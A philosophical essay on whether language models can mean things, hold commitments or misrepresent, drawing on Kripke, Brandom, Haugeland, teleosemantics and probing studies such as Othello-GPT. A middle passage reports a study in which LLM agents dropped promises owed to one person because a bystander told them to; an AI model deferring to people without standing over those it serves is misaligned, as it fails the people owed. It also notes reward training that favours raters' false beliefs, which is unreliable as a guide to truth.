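Ginsborg (2020), in *Going on as one ought*, stresses that everyone here, including the sceptic, accepts that the sum of 68 and 57 is 125. The sceptic doubts that "125" is the answer that accords with what the woman meant by "plus", and asks for a fact about her that makes it so.

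An obvious candidate is her disposition to answer 125, which she had before anyone asked. Kripke objects that her dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them, so she has no disposition to give their sum, although "plus" covers them too. She is also disposed to make mistakes. Suppose she tends to forget to carry, and would have answered 115. If she means whatever function fits her answers, then 115 is not a mistake, because her "plus" stands for a function that gives 115 for 68 and 57. This is an arithmetical version of the disjunction problem. We could try to discount her slips by asking what she would say in ideal conditions, but it is hard to specify those conditions without defining them as the ones in which she gives the sum.

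Kripke also thought that a disposition is the wrong kind of fact, because it is a fact about what she will say, and the sceptic asked what she *should* say. He wrote, "The relation of meaning and intention to future action is normative, not descriptive".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* (2009) separates this complaint from the one about mistakes, with which it is easily confused. To allow for mistakes, a theory only has to avoid making her meaning depend on her answers in a way that guarantees they are right. That requires no "ought", and teleosemantics tries to do it with biological functions. But allowing for mistakes would not satisfy the sceptic. Suppose a theorist finds a principle that takes all her dispositions, filters out the slips and assigns addition to "plus". The sceptic will ask why this principle is the right one, rather than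 another that assigns quus to the same dispositions.

Haukioja (2005), in *Normativity and Mental Content*, suggests that the sceptic's real target is a picture of meaning on which something about a thinker picks out an abstract object, the addition function, which then determines which answers are right. We don't explain a chess player's ability to tell legal moves from illegal ones by saying that her mind picks out the set of all legal moves. That set is just the collection of moves that the rules allow. Haukioja therefore wants to explain first how someone distinguishes correct uses from incorrect ones, starting from her dispositions and from practices of correction, and to treat talk of functions and sets as a convenient summary. On this view, whether an answer is correct can be settled before anybody gives it, and there is no further semantic "ought".

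### Does "correct" imply "ought"?

Paul Boghossian gave the standard argument for such an "ought" in 1989. If "green" means green, it is correct to apply it to green things and incorrect to apply it to others. He took this to imply "a whole set of normative truths about my behavior" with the word. Allan Gibbard also regards correctness as a normative notion. Many people find this obvious, since telling someone that she has used a word incorrectly sounds like a criticism.

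The duty has proved hard to state. "You ought to call a thing green if and only if it is green" is impossible to obey, since it requires you to call every green thing green. Bykvist and Hattiangadi point out that a weaker version, "You ought to call a thing green only if it is green", implies only that you have no duty to call a red thing green, which is compatible with your being allowed to. Daniel Whiting prefers "You *may* call a thing green if and only if it is green". This avoids both problems, but it states a permission rather than an obligation.

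Anandi Hattiangadi, Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss reject the step from "correct" to "ought" altogether. They agree that "green" applies correctly only to green things, but they think "correct" just classifies uses of the word as true or false. If I call a ripe tomato green, I have said something false, but whether I have done anything wrong depends on whether I was lying, joking or testing a microphone. Any "ought" comes from my wish to inform people or my duty not to deceive them. Similarly, if it is raining and I want to stay dry, I ought to take an umbrella, but this doesn't make the fact that it is raining normative.

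Whiting replies that the duty to use words correctly is real but slight, so other considerations can outweigh it. Hattiangadi answers that a real duty, even a slight one, doesn't disappear just because nobody wants to fulfill it. But if neither I nor my listener cares whether what I say about the tomato is true, I don't seem to have any duty to get it right. Whiting insists that saying something false would still be a small violation. The only apparent support for this is the conviction that correctness is normative, which is the point in dispute.

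Boghossian later gave up the claim about language, because a person who knowingly asserts something false has still made an assertion. He thinks belief is different, because it is a norm of belief that one should believe only what is true. He also argues that we can't understand what a content is without understanding its role in belief. On this view, content is normative because belief is.

Critics have attacked both parts of this view. One objection is that the norm gives no guidance. To follow "believe that it is raining only if it is raining", I must first form a view about whether it is raining, and following the norm then just means keeping that view. Another is that the concept of belief may not be fundamental, since there is evidence that children acquire the concept of desire earlier. And even if a norm governs belief, it may apply to believing rather than to the content believed.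 Someone who merely imagines that it is raining has a thought with the same content but violates no norm if it is not raining.

Gibbard's later view, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Normativity of Meaning and Content*, is that the *concept* of meaning is normative but the *property* is not. When we say that "plus" means addition, we are saying something about how one ought to use it, but what makes this true of a speaker could be an ordinary natural fact about her. If Gibbard is right, the "ought" is part of how we talk about meaning and adds no further requirement for a creature or machine to meet.

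I think the critics are right that correctness conditions alone don't imply an "ought". But Ginsborg argues that Kripke never relied on that inference. Kripke's sentence about the woman's answer includes the condition that she intends to accord with her *past* meaning, which Boghossian omits when he quotes it. On Ginsborg's reading, the "ought" connects what the woman meant yesterday with what she says today, and it concerns going on as she should, whether or not she is telling the truth.

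The view that norms give rise to thought also faces a regress. Suppose that having any belief requires following a rule, and that following a rule requires an intention to follow it. That intention has content too, so having it would require following another rule, and so on without end, which means there could never be a first thought. The natural reply is that a rule can bind people who aren't following it, as a country's laws apply to citizens who have never heard of them. The encyclopedia entry suggests that the view may be workable only if norms bind thinkers regardless of their attitudes. But then the view gives little reason to exclude animals or machines, since a dog's failure to recognise any norms wouldn't show that it has no thoughts.

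### Davidson, Brandom and Haugeland

Davidson argued in his 1982 paper "Rational Animals" that nobody can have beliefs without having the concept of belief, and so without understanding that beliefs can be mistaken. His example is a man who believes that there is a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and is surprised to find no coin. To be surprised, Davidson argued, the man must be aware that what he believed was false, which means that he has a belief about a belief. Davidson also thought that a creature could learn the difference between how things seem and how they are only by communicating with others, as when two people respond to the same object and compare their responses. He concluded that creatures without language have no beliefs.

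The weak step in Davidson's argument is the one about surprise. A dog that digs for a bone and doesn't find it may stop, sniff and try somewhere else. Something in the dog has changed because the bone wasn't where the dog expected it to be. Whether the dog also thinks "I was wrong" seems to be a further question. Davidson's example shows that one kind of surprise involves a belief about a belief, but it doesn't show that all belief does.

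*Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) makes a related argument about the concept of truth, starting from Michael Dummett's comparison of truth with winning at chess. Someone who could sort final positions into "won" and "lost", but had no idea that players try to win, would not understand what winning is. In the same way, someone blind to the fact that we try to assert truths and criticise falsehoods would not understand what truth is. This is persuasive about what it takes to have the concept of truth, but a creature might have true beliefs without that concept, unless Davidson is right that belief requires it. Someone can also understand how truth governs assertion without caring about the practice, as a professional liar does.

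Robert Brandom locates the norms in conversation. As *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) explains his view, to assert something is to undertake a commitment, and to understand an assertion is to keep track of what follows from it and whether the speaker is entitled to it, which Brandom calls keeping score. In an example from *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), if I claim that Paris is the capital of France, I commit myself to the claims that Paris is a city in France and that France is a sovereign country, and I can't coherently deny them. Brandom contrasts a person who reports that something is red with a parrot trained to squawk "That's red". The parrot may be just as reliable, but its squawk isn't a claim, because the parrot doesn't take it to follow that the thing is coloured or that it isn't green.

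Brandom holds that commitments exist only because people treat one another as committed. But people can treat someone as committed when she isn't, so the treatment can itself be correct or incorrect. Brandom accepts this, saying it is "norms all the way down". Critics complain that he therefore hasn't explained how creatures without norms could come to have any. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to know what a machine would have to do to take part in such a practice.

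John Haugeland thought that a thinker must *care* whether she gets things right. He had earlier complained that the trouble with computers is that they don't give a damn. "Truth and Rule-Following" (1998) uses chess and science as examples. To treat a piece as a rook is to insist that it behave like one. If a rook seems to move diagonally, a serious player can't ignore it. She has to find out whether she misread the board, her opponent cheated, or the piece was a bishop all along. If this kept happening and she could find no explanation, she would have to give up the game. A physicist whose instruments show something her theory rules out is in the same position, with more at stake.

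Haugeland is surely right that inquiry depends on people who refuse to ignore results that don't fit, but it is less clear that every thought does. A lazy physicist who ignores such results still has thoughts about electrons. Haugeland could reply that she relies on colleagues who take them seriously, much as I rely on botanists when I talk about elms. But then a thinker can rely on other people's commitments, and it isn't obvious why a machine couldn't do the same.

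### Infants and animals

Small children would have trouble meeting any of these conditions. In an experiment that Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published in 1983, children hear about a boy who puts his chocolate in one cupboard and goes out to play. His mother then moves it to another. Most three-year-olds say the boy will look in the second cupboard, where the chocolate now is, and psychologists have usually concluded that they don't yet understand false belief. (Later experiments that measured where infants look suggested an earlier understanding, but attempts to repeat them have had mixed results.) If the usual conclusion is right, Davidson's condition implies that three-year-olds have no beliefs at all. But a child who fails the test says "the second cupboard" because she believes the chocolate is there, so in explaining her failure we already attribute a belief to her.

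Brandom's and Haugeland's conditions are also hard for a young child to meet. Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, mentions a two-year-old who says "want" and points at a cookie. The child can't offer reasons for thinking that there is a cookie, and she isn't upholding any standards for cookies. A defender might say that she is learning to do these things, and that adults treat her as a thinker before she can do them. But this doesn't explain why she points at the cookie and not at the lamp.

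Animals are harder for these views, because they will never join in. Norman Malcolm described a dog that chases a cat towards an oak. The cat swerves at the last moment and runs up a maple, but the dog barks up the oak. The natural explanation is that the dog thinks the cat is in the oak. Even if we reserved the word "thought" for creatures that can give reasons, the mistake would still be the dog's own. So the dog seems to have original intentionality. Davidson also replied to Malcolm that nothing settles whether the dog thinks of the tree as an oak, but that is a point about aspect. The conditions that Davidson, Brandom and Haugeland set seem to describe a responsible thinker, which is a narrower category than a thing with original intentionality.

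Ginsborg has tried to find a middle position. On her account, a speaker means something by a word if she is disposed to use it in a certain way and to regard those uses as appropriate. She doesn't need to grasp a rule first. A toddler who puts a green block with the other green blocks may feel that it belongs there, even if she couldn't say why, whereas a parrot presumably has no such feeling about its squawk. Alexander Miller objects that we can't make sense of regarding a use as appropriate unless the speaker already takes the word to have a meaning. Olivia Sultanescu objects that whether a use is correct should not depend on how it strikes the speaker, and that Ginsborg's account doesn't ensure this independence. Even so, a sense that something belongs is a more plausible minimum requirement for a two-year-old than a concept of false belief.

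### Verdicts on language models

Several writers have used norms to explain what LLMs lack. Tortoreto (2026), in *Dynamic Derived Intentionality in Large Language Models*, places them between maps and people. Tortoreto calls their intentionality "dynamic" because they produce new sentences to suit the context, whereas the marks on a map have a fixed meaning. In this account, their intentionality is still derived because they lack answerability, the standing of a subject whom others can hold to its commitments and ask for reasons. *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models* makes a similar distinction, crediting LLMs with "procedural intentionality", a directedness that doesn't require intrinsic truth-directed content.

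Tortoreto isolates answerability by comparing LLMs with people's implicit beliefs. Both depend on distributed patterns that are learned statistically and hard to inspect. Since they share this kind of vehicle, the remaining difference is that the person is answerable and the LLM is not. On this view, training on human rankings only calibrates the model to norms that exist elsewhere. Tortoreto calls the gap architectural rather than metaphysical, since an artificial system with a quite different architecture could in principle become answerable.

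The comparison is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a statistical vehicle rules out content, but it does less to show that content comes from answerability. Suppose a man assumes, without noticing, that nurses are women, so he walks past two male nurses on a hospital ward to find someone to ask. His assumption is already about nurses before anyone challenges it, though a challenge may make him responsible for it. Getting norms from others can't disqualify a thinker, because children get theirs from their parents. The test must be whether the child, or the machine, makes those norms its own.

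Leighton distinguishes norm-sensitive systems, which adjust to norms through learned patterns of behavior, from norm-responsible systems, which recognise themselves as bound by norms. LLMs, in Leighton's view, are only norm-sensitive. An LLM that says Sydney is the capital of Australia apologises and corrects itself when a user points out that the capital is Canberra, but it may say Sydney again in a new conversation. Leighton concludes that the correction only changed which words were likely in that conversation, and that the model never committed to avoiding the mistake.

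That conclusion is too quick. A man with severe amnesia might sincerely take back a claim and then repeat it the next morning. His lapse shows only that the commitment he made didn't last. Developers can also give an LLM a memory that carries over between conversations. Leighton replies that retrieving a statement is different from owning it, since the system may repeat or drop what it retrieves depending on what the new context makes likely. This argument is better, but it makes the answer depend on how a given system uses its memory, which can vary between systems.

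Leighton also writes that the gap is "not an engineering deficiency", and elsewhere that the analysis covers only current architectures and training methods. These claims can both be true, because the difference between following a norm and owning it is conceptual. Training can't remove that difference, but the difference doesn't tell us which systems own their norms.

Not everyone shares Leighton's starting point that LLMs have no mental states. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, discuss interpretationism, on which a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behavior well. This view doesn't require the system to be answerable to norms. It allows that very simple creatures could have attitudes, and that an LLM that uses a new name to refer to a new thing could too.

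*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet 2026) is mainly about moral responsibility. Keshet argues that responsibility requires an agent who can bear commitments, that such an agent needs intrinsic intentionality and the ability to regard its actions as its own, and that LLMs have neither. A thermometer that shows the wrong temperature has malfunctioned, Keshet says, but it is not mistaken, because the reading means nothing to the thermometer. Keshet also holds that the randomness in how an LLM selects words doesn't make its output a decision, any more than rolling dice would.

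The point about randomness is right. But the argument can't support the claim that LLMs lack original intentionality, because that claim is one of its premises. Keshet supports the premise with Searle's claims about symbols and a description of how LLMs learn to predict text. Keshet also writes that sampling plays no part in training, which overlooks the later training that rewards a model for answers it generates.

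Keshet's other evidence is that an LLM may assert in one context that people ought to keep their promises and justify breaking them in another, without any capacity to reconcile the two. People contradict themselves too, and we don't conclude that they have no commitments. The test is what they do when someone points out the contradiction. If we show an LLM both passages, it will probably produce a paragraph that reconciles them. It is harder to find out whether that paragraph changes what the LLM does next.

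### What would count as holding oneself to a commitment?

According to Leighton, a system would have to identify its earlier reasoning as its own, treat it as a constraint on what it does later, and take responsibility for any conflict by defending, revising or retracting what it said. Researchers can test for at least some of this. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs* proposes a measure of whether a model stands by what its assertions commit it to. A high score would be evidence of a commitment but not proof, since a well-edited encyclopedia is also consistent.

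Promises are a better test, because a promise gives one particular person a claim on you. Suppose an LLM agent promises Ana that it will send her the sales figures on Friday. On Thursday Ben, who has no part in the promise, tells the agent not to send them. Only Ana can release the agent from its promise, so it should still send them. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) tested LLM agents on cases like this in simulated workplace chats. Smaller models kept promises even after the person they had promised released them. Larger models, and models that reason before answering, dropped promises when anyone directly told them to. When a bystander tried to reinstate a promise, nearly all the models obeyed.

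An agent that drops its promise to Ana because Ben said so is following the latest instruction rather than treating the promise as owed to Ana. But this fault was fairly easy to correct. Telling the models who had the standing to release them from a promise stopped them from deferring to the wrong people, and an agent that had this rule could keep track of its promises in its own ledger. The evidence is limited, since the workplace and its messages were artificial and most runs used a single sample with the reasoning switched off.

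An agent with the rule and the ledger might hold itself to its promises even though the researchers supplied the rule, since somebody has to teach children about promises too. A more informative test would be to see what the agent does when sending the figures gets in the way of another task and nothing in the conversation reminds it of Ana. If it forgot, would it tell her without being asked, send the figures late and do better the next time? An agent that did this reliably would meet most of Leighton's conditions, as far as anyone could observe. Haugeland would still ask whether it cared. If caring means more than refusing to let the matter drop, he would need to explain what else it involves.

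Sambrotta (2023), in *If God Looked Into AIs, Would He Be Able To See There*, asks whether LLMs can be genuine language users if nobody holds them responsible for what they produce. But holding something responsible is not enough to give it thoughts. In maritime law, a court can hear a claim against a ship, arrest the ship and sell it to pay the debt, yet nobody thinks the ship has made a commitment. To have thoughts, the thing we hold responsible must at least be able to respond to our demands and change what it does because of them.

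Even that might leave its commitments derived. *Asymmetric Communication* argues that an algorithm's output can lead people to keep score even if the algorithm keeps none. If the agent has promised Ana the figures only in the sense that she and her colleagues treat it as having promised, its commitment depends on them, as a map's meaning depends on its readers. On Brandom's view a person's commitments also depend on how others treat her, but she treats them as committed in return. So the agent would have to keep score on Ana too, for example by noticing that she had promised to check the figures and hadn't. Developers could train an agent to complain about such lapses, just as they can train it to apologise. The complaints would be better evidence that the agent keeps score if it then relied a little less on Ana's promises.

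## Can an artificial system be wrong by a standard of its own?

The dog that barked up the oak was wrong about where the cat was, although nobody could hold the dog answerable for the mistake. A machine that can't be held answerable might be wrong in the same way, but only if the standard it fails to meet is its own. When a calculator with a faulty chip shows 115 for 68 + 57, the standard is ours, because people make calculators to add.

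The sentences an LLM produces can't show that it has a standard of its own, because their meaning comes from English. "The capital of Australia is Sydney" would be just as false printed on a mug. The LLM's activations are better candidates, since no convention of language fixes their meaning.

### Four possible standards

Suppose that a pattern of activations leads an LLM to complete "The capital of Australia is" with "Sydney". The pattern might be wrong by any of four standards:

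- the designers' purpose, if they wanted a system that gives true answers;
- the prediction loss, which measures the network's error in predicting the next word;
- the later reward, which comes from human raters or from software;
- the users' purposes, if a student wants the right answer for her homework.

A stuck fuel gauge is wrong by the standard of its designers' purpose. In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant similarly argues that LLMs represent a class of appropriate text that their makers construct, and do not directly represent the world. If so, "Sydney" is wrong when the makers would exclude it from that class, though the makers of a comedy chatbot might include it.

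Users' purposes are even further removed from the machine. Verhaegh (2009), in *Pre-Determinant Cognition in Neural Networks*, describes a tiny network that outputs 0 when both inputs are 0, and 1 otherwise. If a user reads 1 as "true" and 0 as "false", the network computes "or". Verhaegh relies on this interpretation when treating the output as a judgment. But if the user swaps the labels, the same network computes "and", because its output now means "true" only when both inputs do. Someone who wanted "or" would then find it wrong on two of the four possible input pairs, although nothing in the network had changed.

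People also choose the prediction loss and the later reward, but these change the network. A designer's hope that an LLM will be truthful has no effect on its weights unless it affects the training. So if any of the four standards belongs to the network itself, it is probably the prediction loss or the reward.

### The capital of Australia

Suppose that 60% of the training texts that contain the words "The capital of Australia is" continue with "Sydney", and the other 40% with "Canberra". The usual measure of prediction loss is cross-entropy. For each text, the loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gave to the word that actually came next. If the network gives "Sydney" a probability of *q* and "Canberra" the rest, its average loss is

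L(q) = −0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q).

The slope of this curve is −0.6/*q* + 0.4/(1 − *q*), which is zero when *q* = 0.6. The network therefore does best by matching the texts.

| Probability of "Sydney" | Probability of "Canberra" | Average loss | Share of true answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 40% |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.98 | 10% |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 2.77 | 99% |

A network that gives "Sydney" 0.6 has the lowest possible loss. If we sample its answers from its probabilities, it will name the wrong city six times in ten. The network that nearly always names the right city has about four times the loss. So giving "Sydney" 0.6 is a success by the standard of prediction loss, even though it is an error by the standard of truth.

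Whether a state of the network is wrong depends on what it is about. The state is wrong only if it is about Australia, because 0.6 is exactly right as the probability that the word comes next in texts like these.

The prediction loss sets a standard that a model can fail to meet. The network that gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.9 is wrong even about the texts. Some models can't avoid such failures. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) discusses trigram models, which predict each word from the two words before it. A trigram model has to make the same prediction after "The capital of Australia is the city of" and "The capital of Austria is the city of", because both end in "city of". If the two are equally common, it will name the wrong city at least half the time. But this is a failure to predict text, and it doesn't yet show that any state of the model is wrong about Australia.

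A network might still come to represent Australia as a means of predicting text. Suppose that geographers wrote the 40% of texts that say "Canberra", and careless people wrote the rest. A network that could identify the type of writer from the earlier sentences could bring its loss close to zero. To do that, it would need an internal state carrying the geographers' answer. That state might represent the capital of Australia, or it might represent the word geographers write after "The capital of Australia is". In these texts, the geographers' word always names the capital, so the prediction loss can't determine which of the two the state represents. The frog example raised the same difficulty, because the small dark moving things in the frog's pond were flies.

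Now suppose that developers train the network further to give truthful answers, with a reward of 1 for "Canberra" and 0 for "Sydney". Its average reward is 0.4 at the start, and training pushes the probability of "Canberra" towards 1. "Sydney" now counts as a failure by the reward as well as being false. According to *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024), Coelho Mollo and Millière also think this stage matters, because it may give a network a function that involves the world, which prediction alone hardly does.

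But rewards often come from people. If 70% of the raters believed that Sydney was Australia's capital, "Sydney" would earn 0.7 on average and "Canberra" 0.3, and training would push the network towards the false answer. This training favours whatever raters approve of, so it favours the truth only when they know it. By contrast, when a program checks whether the network's code runs, the reward depends on what the code does rather than on what anyone thinks of it.

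An agent trained by reward also may not adopt the reward function as its goal, as Ward (2025) notes in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*. This is a problem for anyone who wants to infer a network's goals from its training, but less of one for teleosemantics, which depends on what the training favoured in the past rather than on the network's current goals.

### When does an activation represent something?

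An LLM has so many activations that some are bound to correlate with almost anything. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three conditions for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property of the input, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural:

- Information: the pattern bears information about the property.
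- Use: the system uses this information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: an activation could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

Researchers test whether activations carry information about a property by training a probe, a small separate program, to predict the property from the activations. If *Z* is the property and *h* the activations, this information is I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h), our uncertainty about the property before seeing the activations minus our uncertainty afterwards. If the property is whether a sentence's subject is singular, and half the sentences have singular subjects, we start with one bit of uncertainty. A probe's average loss on new sentences can't be lower than the uncertainty that remains after seeing the activations, so if the loss is 0.1 bits, the activations carry at least 0.9 bits of information about whether the subject is singular.

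A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information. Harding's test for use is to remove the information from the activations, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the network does worse at its task. Engineers know every calculation in the network but not how its later layers extract this information, so Harding proposes removing whatever any plausible probe, typically a simple one, could read.

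Harding imagines that BERT, a language model from 2018, is classifying sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical and wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". This may happen because an activation marks "waltzes" as a verb and the later layers process the sentence accordingly. On Harding's account, the activation is incorrect because it leads the rest of the network to treat the input as having a property it lacks.

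This is a useful definition of error, but Harding stipulates the task. The activation is wrong if the task is judging grammar, but might be right if the task is predicting which sentences a beginner in English would reject. Harding does this to set aside the question of whether an LLM's states have meaning independently of human interpretation. So a network can meet all three conditions without having a standard of its own.

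Not everyone thinks that error should be a condition. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that representation and misrepresentation alone explain nothing about a system's behavior, so we needn't include misrepresentation to diagnose whether something is a representation. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), which already asks for accuracy and use, calls Harding's condition redundant for its purposes. Omitting the condition is reasonable when we already know which property we are looking for, but it doesn't help us decide whether a state is about Australia's capital or about what people write, because those two contents differ only in the cases where one of them would be wrong.

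### Goldstein and Levinstein's case

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that LLMs do represent the world. They don't defend a single theory of representation. They take conditions from several leading theories and argue that LLMs meet each one:

- Information: internal states carry information about the world.
- Causal power: these states affect what the system does.
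- Reasoning: they affect it in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning.
- Structure: relations among the states mirror relations among the things they represent.
- Selection: the states emerged from a process like evolution.

Their evidence for structure includes an experiment by Patel and Pavlick on GPT-3, which was trained only on text. The researchers showed it grids of 0s with a single 1 and gave it a few examples describing where the 1 was. It could answer questions about south and west after seeing examples that used only northerly and easterly directions. It could also learn new mappings when the researchers rotated the grids. A few examples that matched names of reds with numerical codes also helped it predict the codes for blues.

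Structure alone can't determine what a state is about, because several sets of things may have the same structure, as Goldstein and Levinstein accept. Mallory, in *Representation in LLMs*, adds that a medium can vary in ways that no operation in the system is sensitive to. For example, beads on a string could match the heights of a row of mountains, but if the string is just holding up a curtain, nothing uses the match.

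None of the five conditions explicitly requires that a state can be wrong. Goldstein and Levinstein say they are looking for states with truth conditions, but only the selection condition seems able to supply a standard of correctness. A state can carry information, cause behavior and mirror a structure without anything determining when it is mistaken. They also leave open whether LLMs have beliefs and desires, which they think requires stable dispositions to act. They allow that the conditions come in degrees, so even a Roomba robot vacuum may meet some of them slightly.

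### Othello-GPT

Goldstein and Levinstein's main example is a 2023 experiment by Li and colleagues on Othello, a game in which players place black and white pieces on a board of 64 squares. The researchers trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3". They didn't give it the rules or a picture of the board, yet the moves it predicted were mostly legal. They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the model's activations alone. The probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time.

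That result shows that the activations carry information about the board, but the activations could have contained only the list of moves, and the probes could have learned to compute the board from it. So the researchers edited the activations. When they changed the state for a square from black to white, for example, the model's predictions shifted to fit the altered board and included moves that were illegal in the actual game, which is good evidence that the model uses the information. A version trained on games that began with three of Othello's four possible opening moves did equally well on games that began with the fourth, so the model was also not just recalling old games.

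The editing also produced something that looks like an error, because the model had a state for "white" when the moves implied that the square was black. Here the prediction loss seems to supply a suitable standard. The model trained on legal games, so tracking the wrong board would have led it to predict the wrong moves and raised its loss. In the Australian example, by contrast, most of the texts were false and the truth raised the loss.

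But the researchers produced this error by tampering, much as someone might mislead the magnetic bacteria with a bar magnet. It would be more informative to find cases in which an unedited model had the wrong state for a square and predicted an illegal move because of it. We can't identify such cases from the 1.7% figure, since the mistakes could be the probe's rather than the model's.

Othello-GPT is also a weak test of whether a model represents the world. The model worked only with lists of moves, never with a physical board. Goldstein and Levinstein concede that the rules of Othello are essentially a kind of language in which some moves are grammatical. They also cite Lin and colleagues, who suggest that the model chooses moves using thousands of narrow rules, and Vafa and colleagues, who found that language models' internal models of games and city maps vary in coherence.

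Gurnee and Tegmark probed the Llama-2 models and found a closer link to the world. Activations for the names of places and events carried information about their locations and dates. By 2025, researchers could also trace chains of steps through a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Goldstein and Levinstein report that it combined separately stored facts to answer questions and activated features for rhyming words before it wrote the line leading up to them. The tracing is evidence that the model uses the information it stores, but it doesn't settle what would make that information wrong.

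### Looking for truth inside a model

If an LLM represents the world, it might also have a state that distinguishes true answers from false ones. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask whether a model that says the capital of Australia is Sydney knows that this is wrong. They fed 11 models correct and incorrect answers to 817 questions, many of which invite common misconceptions, and trained a probe on each model's last-token activations to distinguish the correct answers from the incorrect ones. The probes scored a random correct answer higher than a random incorrect one between 80% and 97% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

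The signal was simple. The researchers reduced the activations to between two and eight dimensions, averaged them separately for correct and incorrect answers, and classified each new answer by which average it was closer to. This did about as well as a trained probe.

This is strong evidence that the models contain information about which answers are correct, at least for these questions, but weaker evidence that they have a state that represents truth in general. A probe trained on one set of questions scored only 0.39 to 0.66 on others. Training on several sets raised the scores to between 0.73 and 0.91 for instruction-tuned models with at least a billion parameters. But a mixture of signals, each useful for a different kind of question, might also explain that improvement.

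Cho and colleagues also tested whether the models use the signal. When they pushed the activations along the direction that separates correct from incorrect answers, the rate of false answers changed by 9.1 percentage points, so the signal seems to affect what the models do. When they erased the signal, detection fell to chance, but this shows only that the detector needed it. To establish that the models needed it, they would have to show that erasing it made the models' own answers worse.

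If a model produced "Sydney" while its signal marked "Sydney" as incorrect, the output would be false but the signal would be right. In the internal error we are looking for, the signal marks "Sydney" as correct and the model outputs "Sydney" for that reason. Cho and colleagues' probes far outperformed the models' ratings of their own answers on the misconception questions, but only matched those ratings on ordinary questions. This suggests that the models carry information that their ratings don't reflect. It doesn't show that any state has the function of marking the truth, so it can't show that such a state has failed to do so.

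Arithmetic makes a simpler test, because the right answer doesn't depend on what most people write. Suppose that a model adds 368 and 157, forgets to carry and gives 415 instead of 525. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) reports that probes could recover both the model's answer and the correct one from its activations, even when the two differed. A detector that compared them could predict whether the model would get the first digit wrong, with 80–90% accuracy in the later layers. The activations therefore held information about the error, but the experiment doesn't show that the model used it. A model that gives 415 while its activations carry information about 525 has evidently not used that information well. Since the activations also contain the original numbers, one would want to rule out that the probe did the addition itself.

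The most cautious of these experiments concerns statements that are impossible, not just false. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) finds a signal that distinguishes coherent from incoherent statements. The signal was weak or absent where the text entered the network, grew stronger through the layers, and worked for kinds of statement that the probe had not been trained on. In layers 17 and 18 it was especially good at predicting how the model would classify a statement. The paper does not conclude that the model represents impossibility. The model often classified different kinds of incoherence as paradox, so the signal may mean only that a statement resists an ordinary reading. The experiment gives evidence that the model carries this information, and perhaps a hint that the model uses it, but no evidence that the signal can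 be wrong. If the signal means "hard to read in the ordinary way", it is correct when it responds to a difficult but true sentence in a physics book.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a mapping between a model's internal states and some part of the world doesn't show that the model represents that part. Models can have similar internal geometry without being sensitive to the same property. Landau and Keren (2026) argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that such correlations can't solve the disjunction problem. They report a proof that the number of possible accidental correlations grows as models get larger. So a probe's success on a very large model may be weaker evidence of representation than the same success on a small one.

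### A mistake or a strange rule?

Even with complete access to a network, we have to decide which of its responses count as mistakes. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) explain why in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. A network might go into one state when the expressions on two faces match and another when they don't. Suppose it classifies 999 of 1,000 pairs correctly, but goes into the "same" state for the remaining pair, a smile and a frown. We can say that the network computes sameness and made one mistake, or that it computes a slightly odd rule, "same, or this particular smile and frown", and made none. The odd rule describes the network's past behavior more accurately.

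This is the disjunction problem again, in a system we can inspect completely. Geiger and colleagues conclude that we can call the state a misrepresentation only if we prefer the simpler description, although it is less accurate. They also discuss a theorem by Sutter and colleagues that shows how many descriptions we could choose from. Roughly, if a network performs a task, is large enough and loses little information between its layers, we can describe it as implementing any algorithm for that task, provided we allow complicated enough translations of its activations.

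Geiger and colleagues reply that a good description should also predict what the network will do in new cases. If the network has learned sameness, it should compare arrows as well as faces, whereas the odd rule about one smile and one frown gives us no prediction about arrows. So the preference for simplicity isn't just a matter of taste. Still, whether the network has made an error then depends on which explanation we find most useful, and a critic can say that this standard is again ours as observers.

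Geiger and colleagues also mention that the larger system containing the network might treat the odd response as an error and tend to correct it, which would bring the standard closer to the system. For example, an LLM agent might write a program, predict that it will run, and then run it. If the program crashes, the agent rewrites it until it works. The agent changes the program because the crash didn't fit the prediction. Describing its original state as "the program will run, or it will crash in this way" would leave that change unexplained. This doesn't give every activation in the network a definite content, but here the success or failure of the prediction affects what the agent does, even if nobody is observing it.

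### Can training do what evolution does?

Teleosemantics offers a more general answer, because it would give states a standard even when nothing corrects them. It applies to a network only if training can give the network functions, and Goldstein and Levinstein think it can. Training keeps arrangements of weights that lower the loss, much as natural selection keeps traits that help organisms survive and reproduce. Mutations are random, while training moves the weights in a direction that lowers the loss. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that this difference doesn't matter, because each process creates a clear sense of a goal and of normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

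The philosopher Nicholas Shea likewise treats learning and natural selection as examples of stabilising processes, which help explain why systems that represent things arise. According to Landau and Keren, Shea's theory also allows that Swampman could acquire contents once he began to learn from feedback. Harding notes that even whole models undergo selection, since the less successful ones soon fall out of use.

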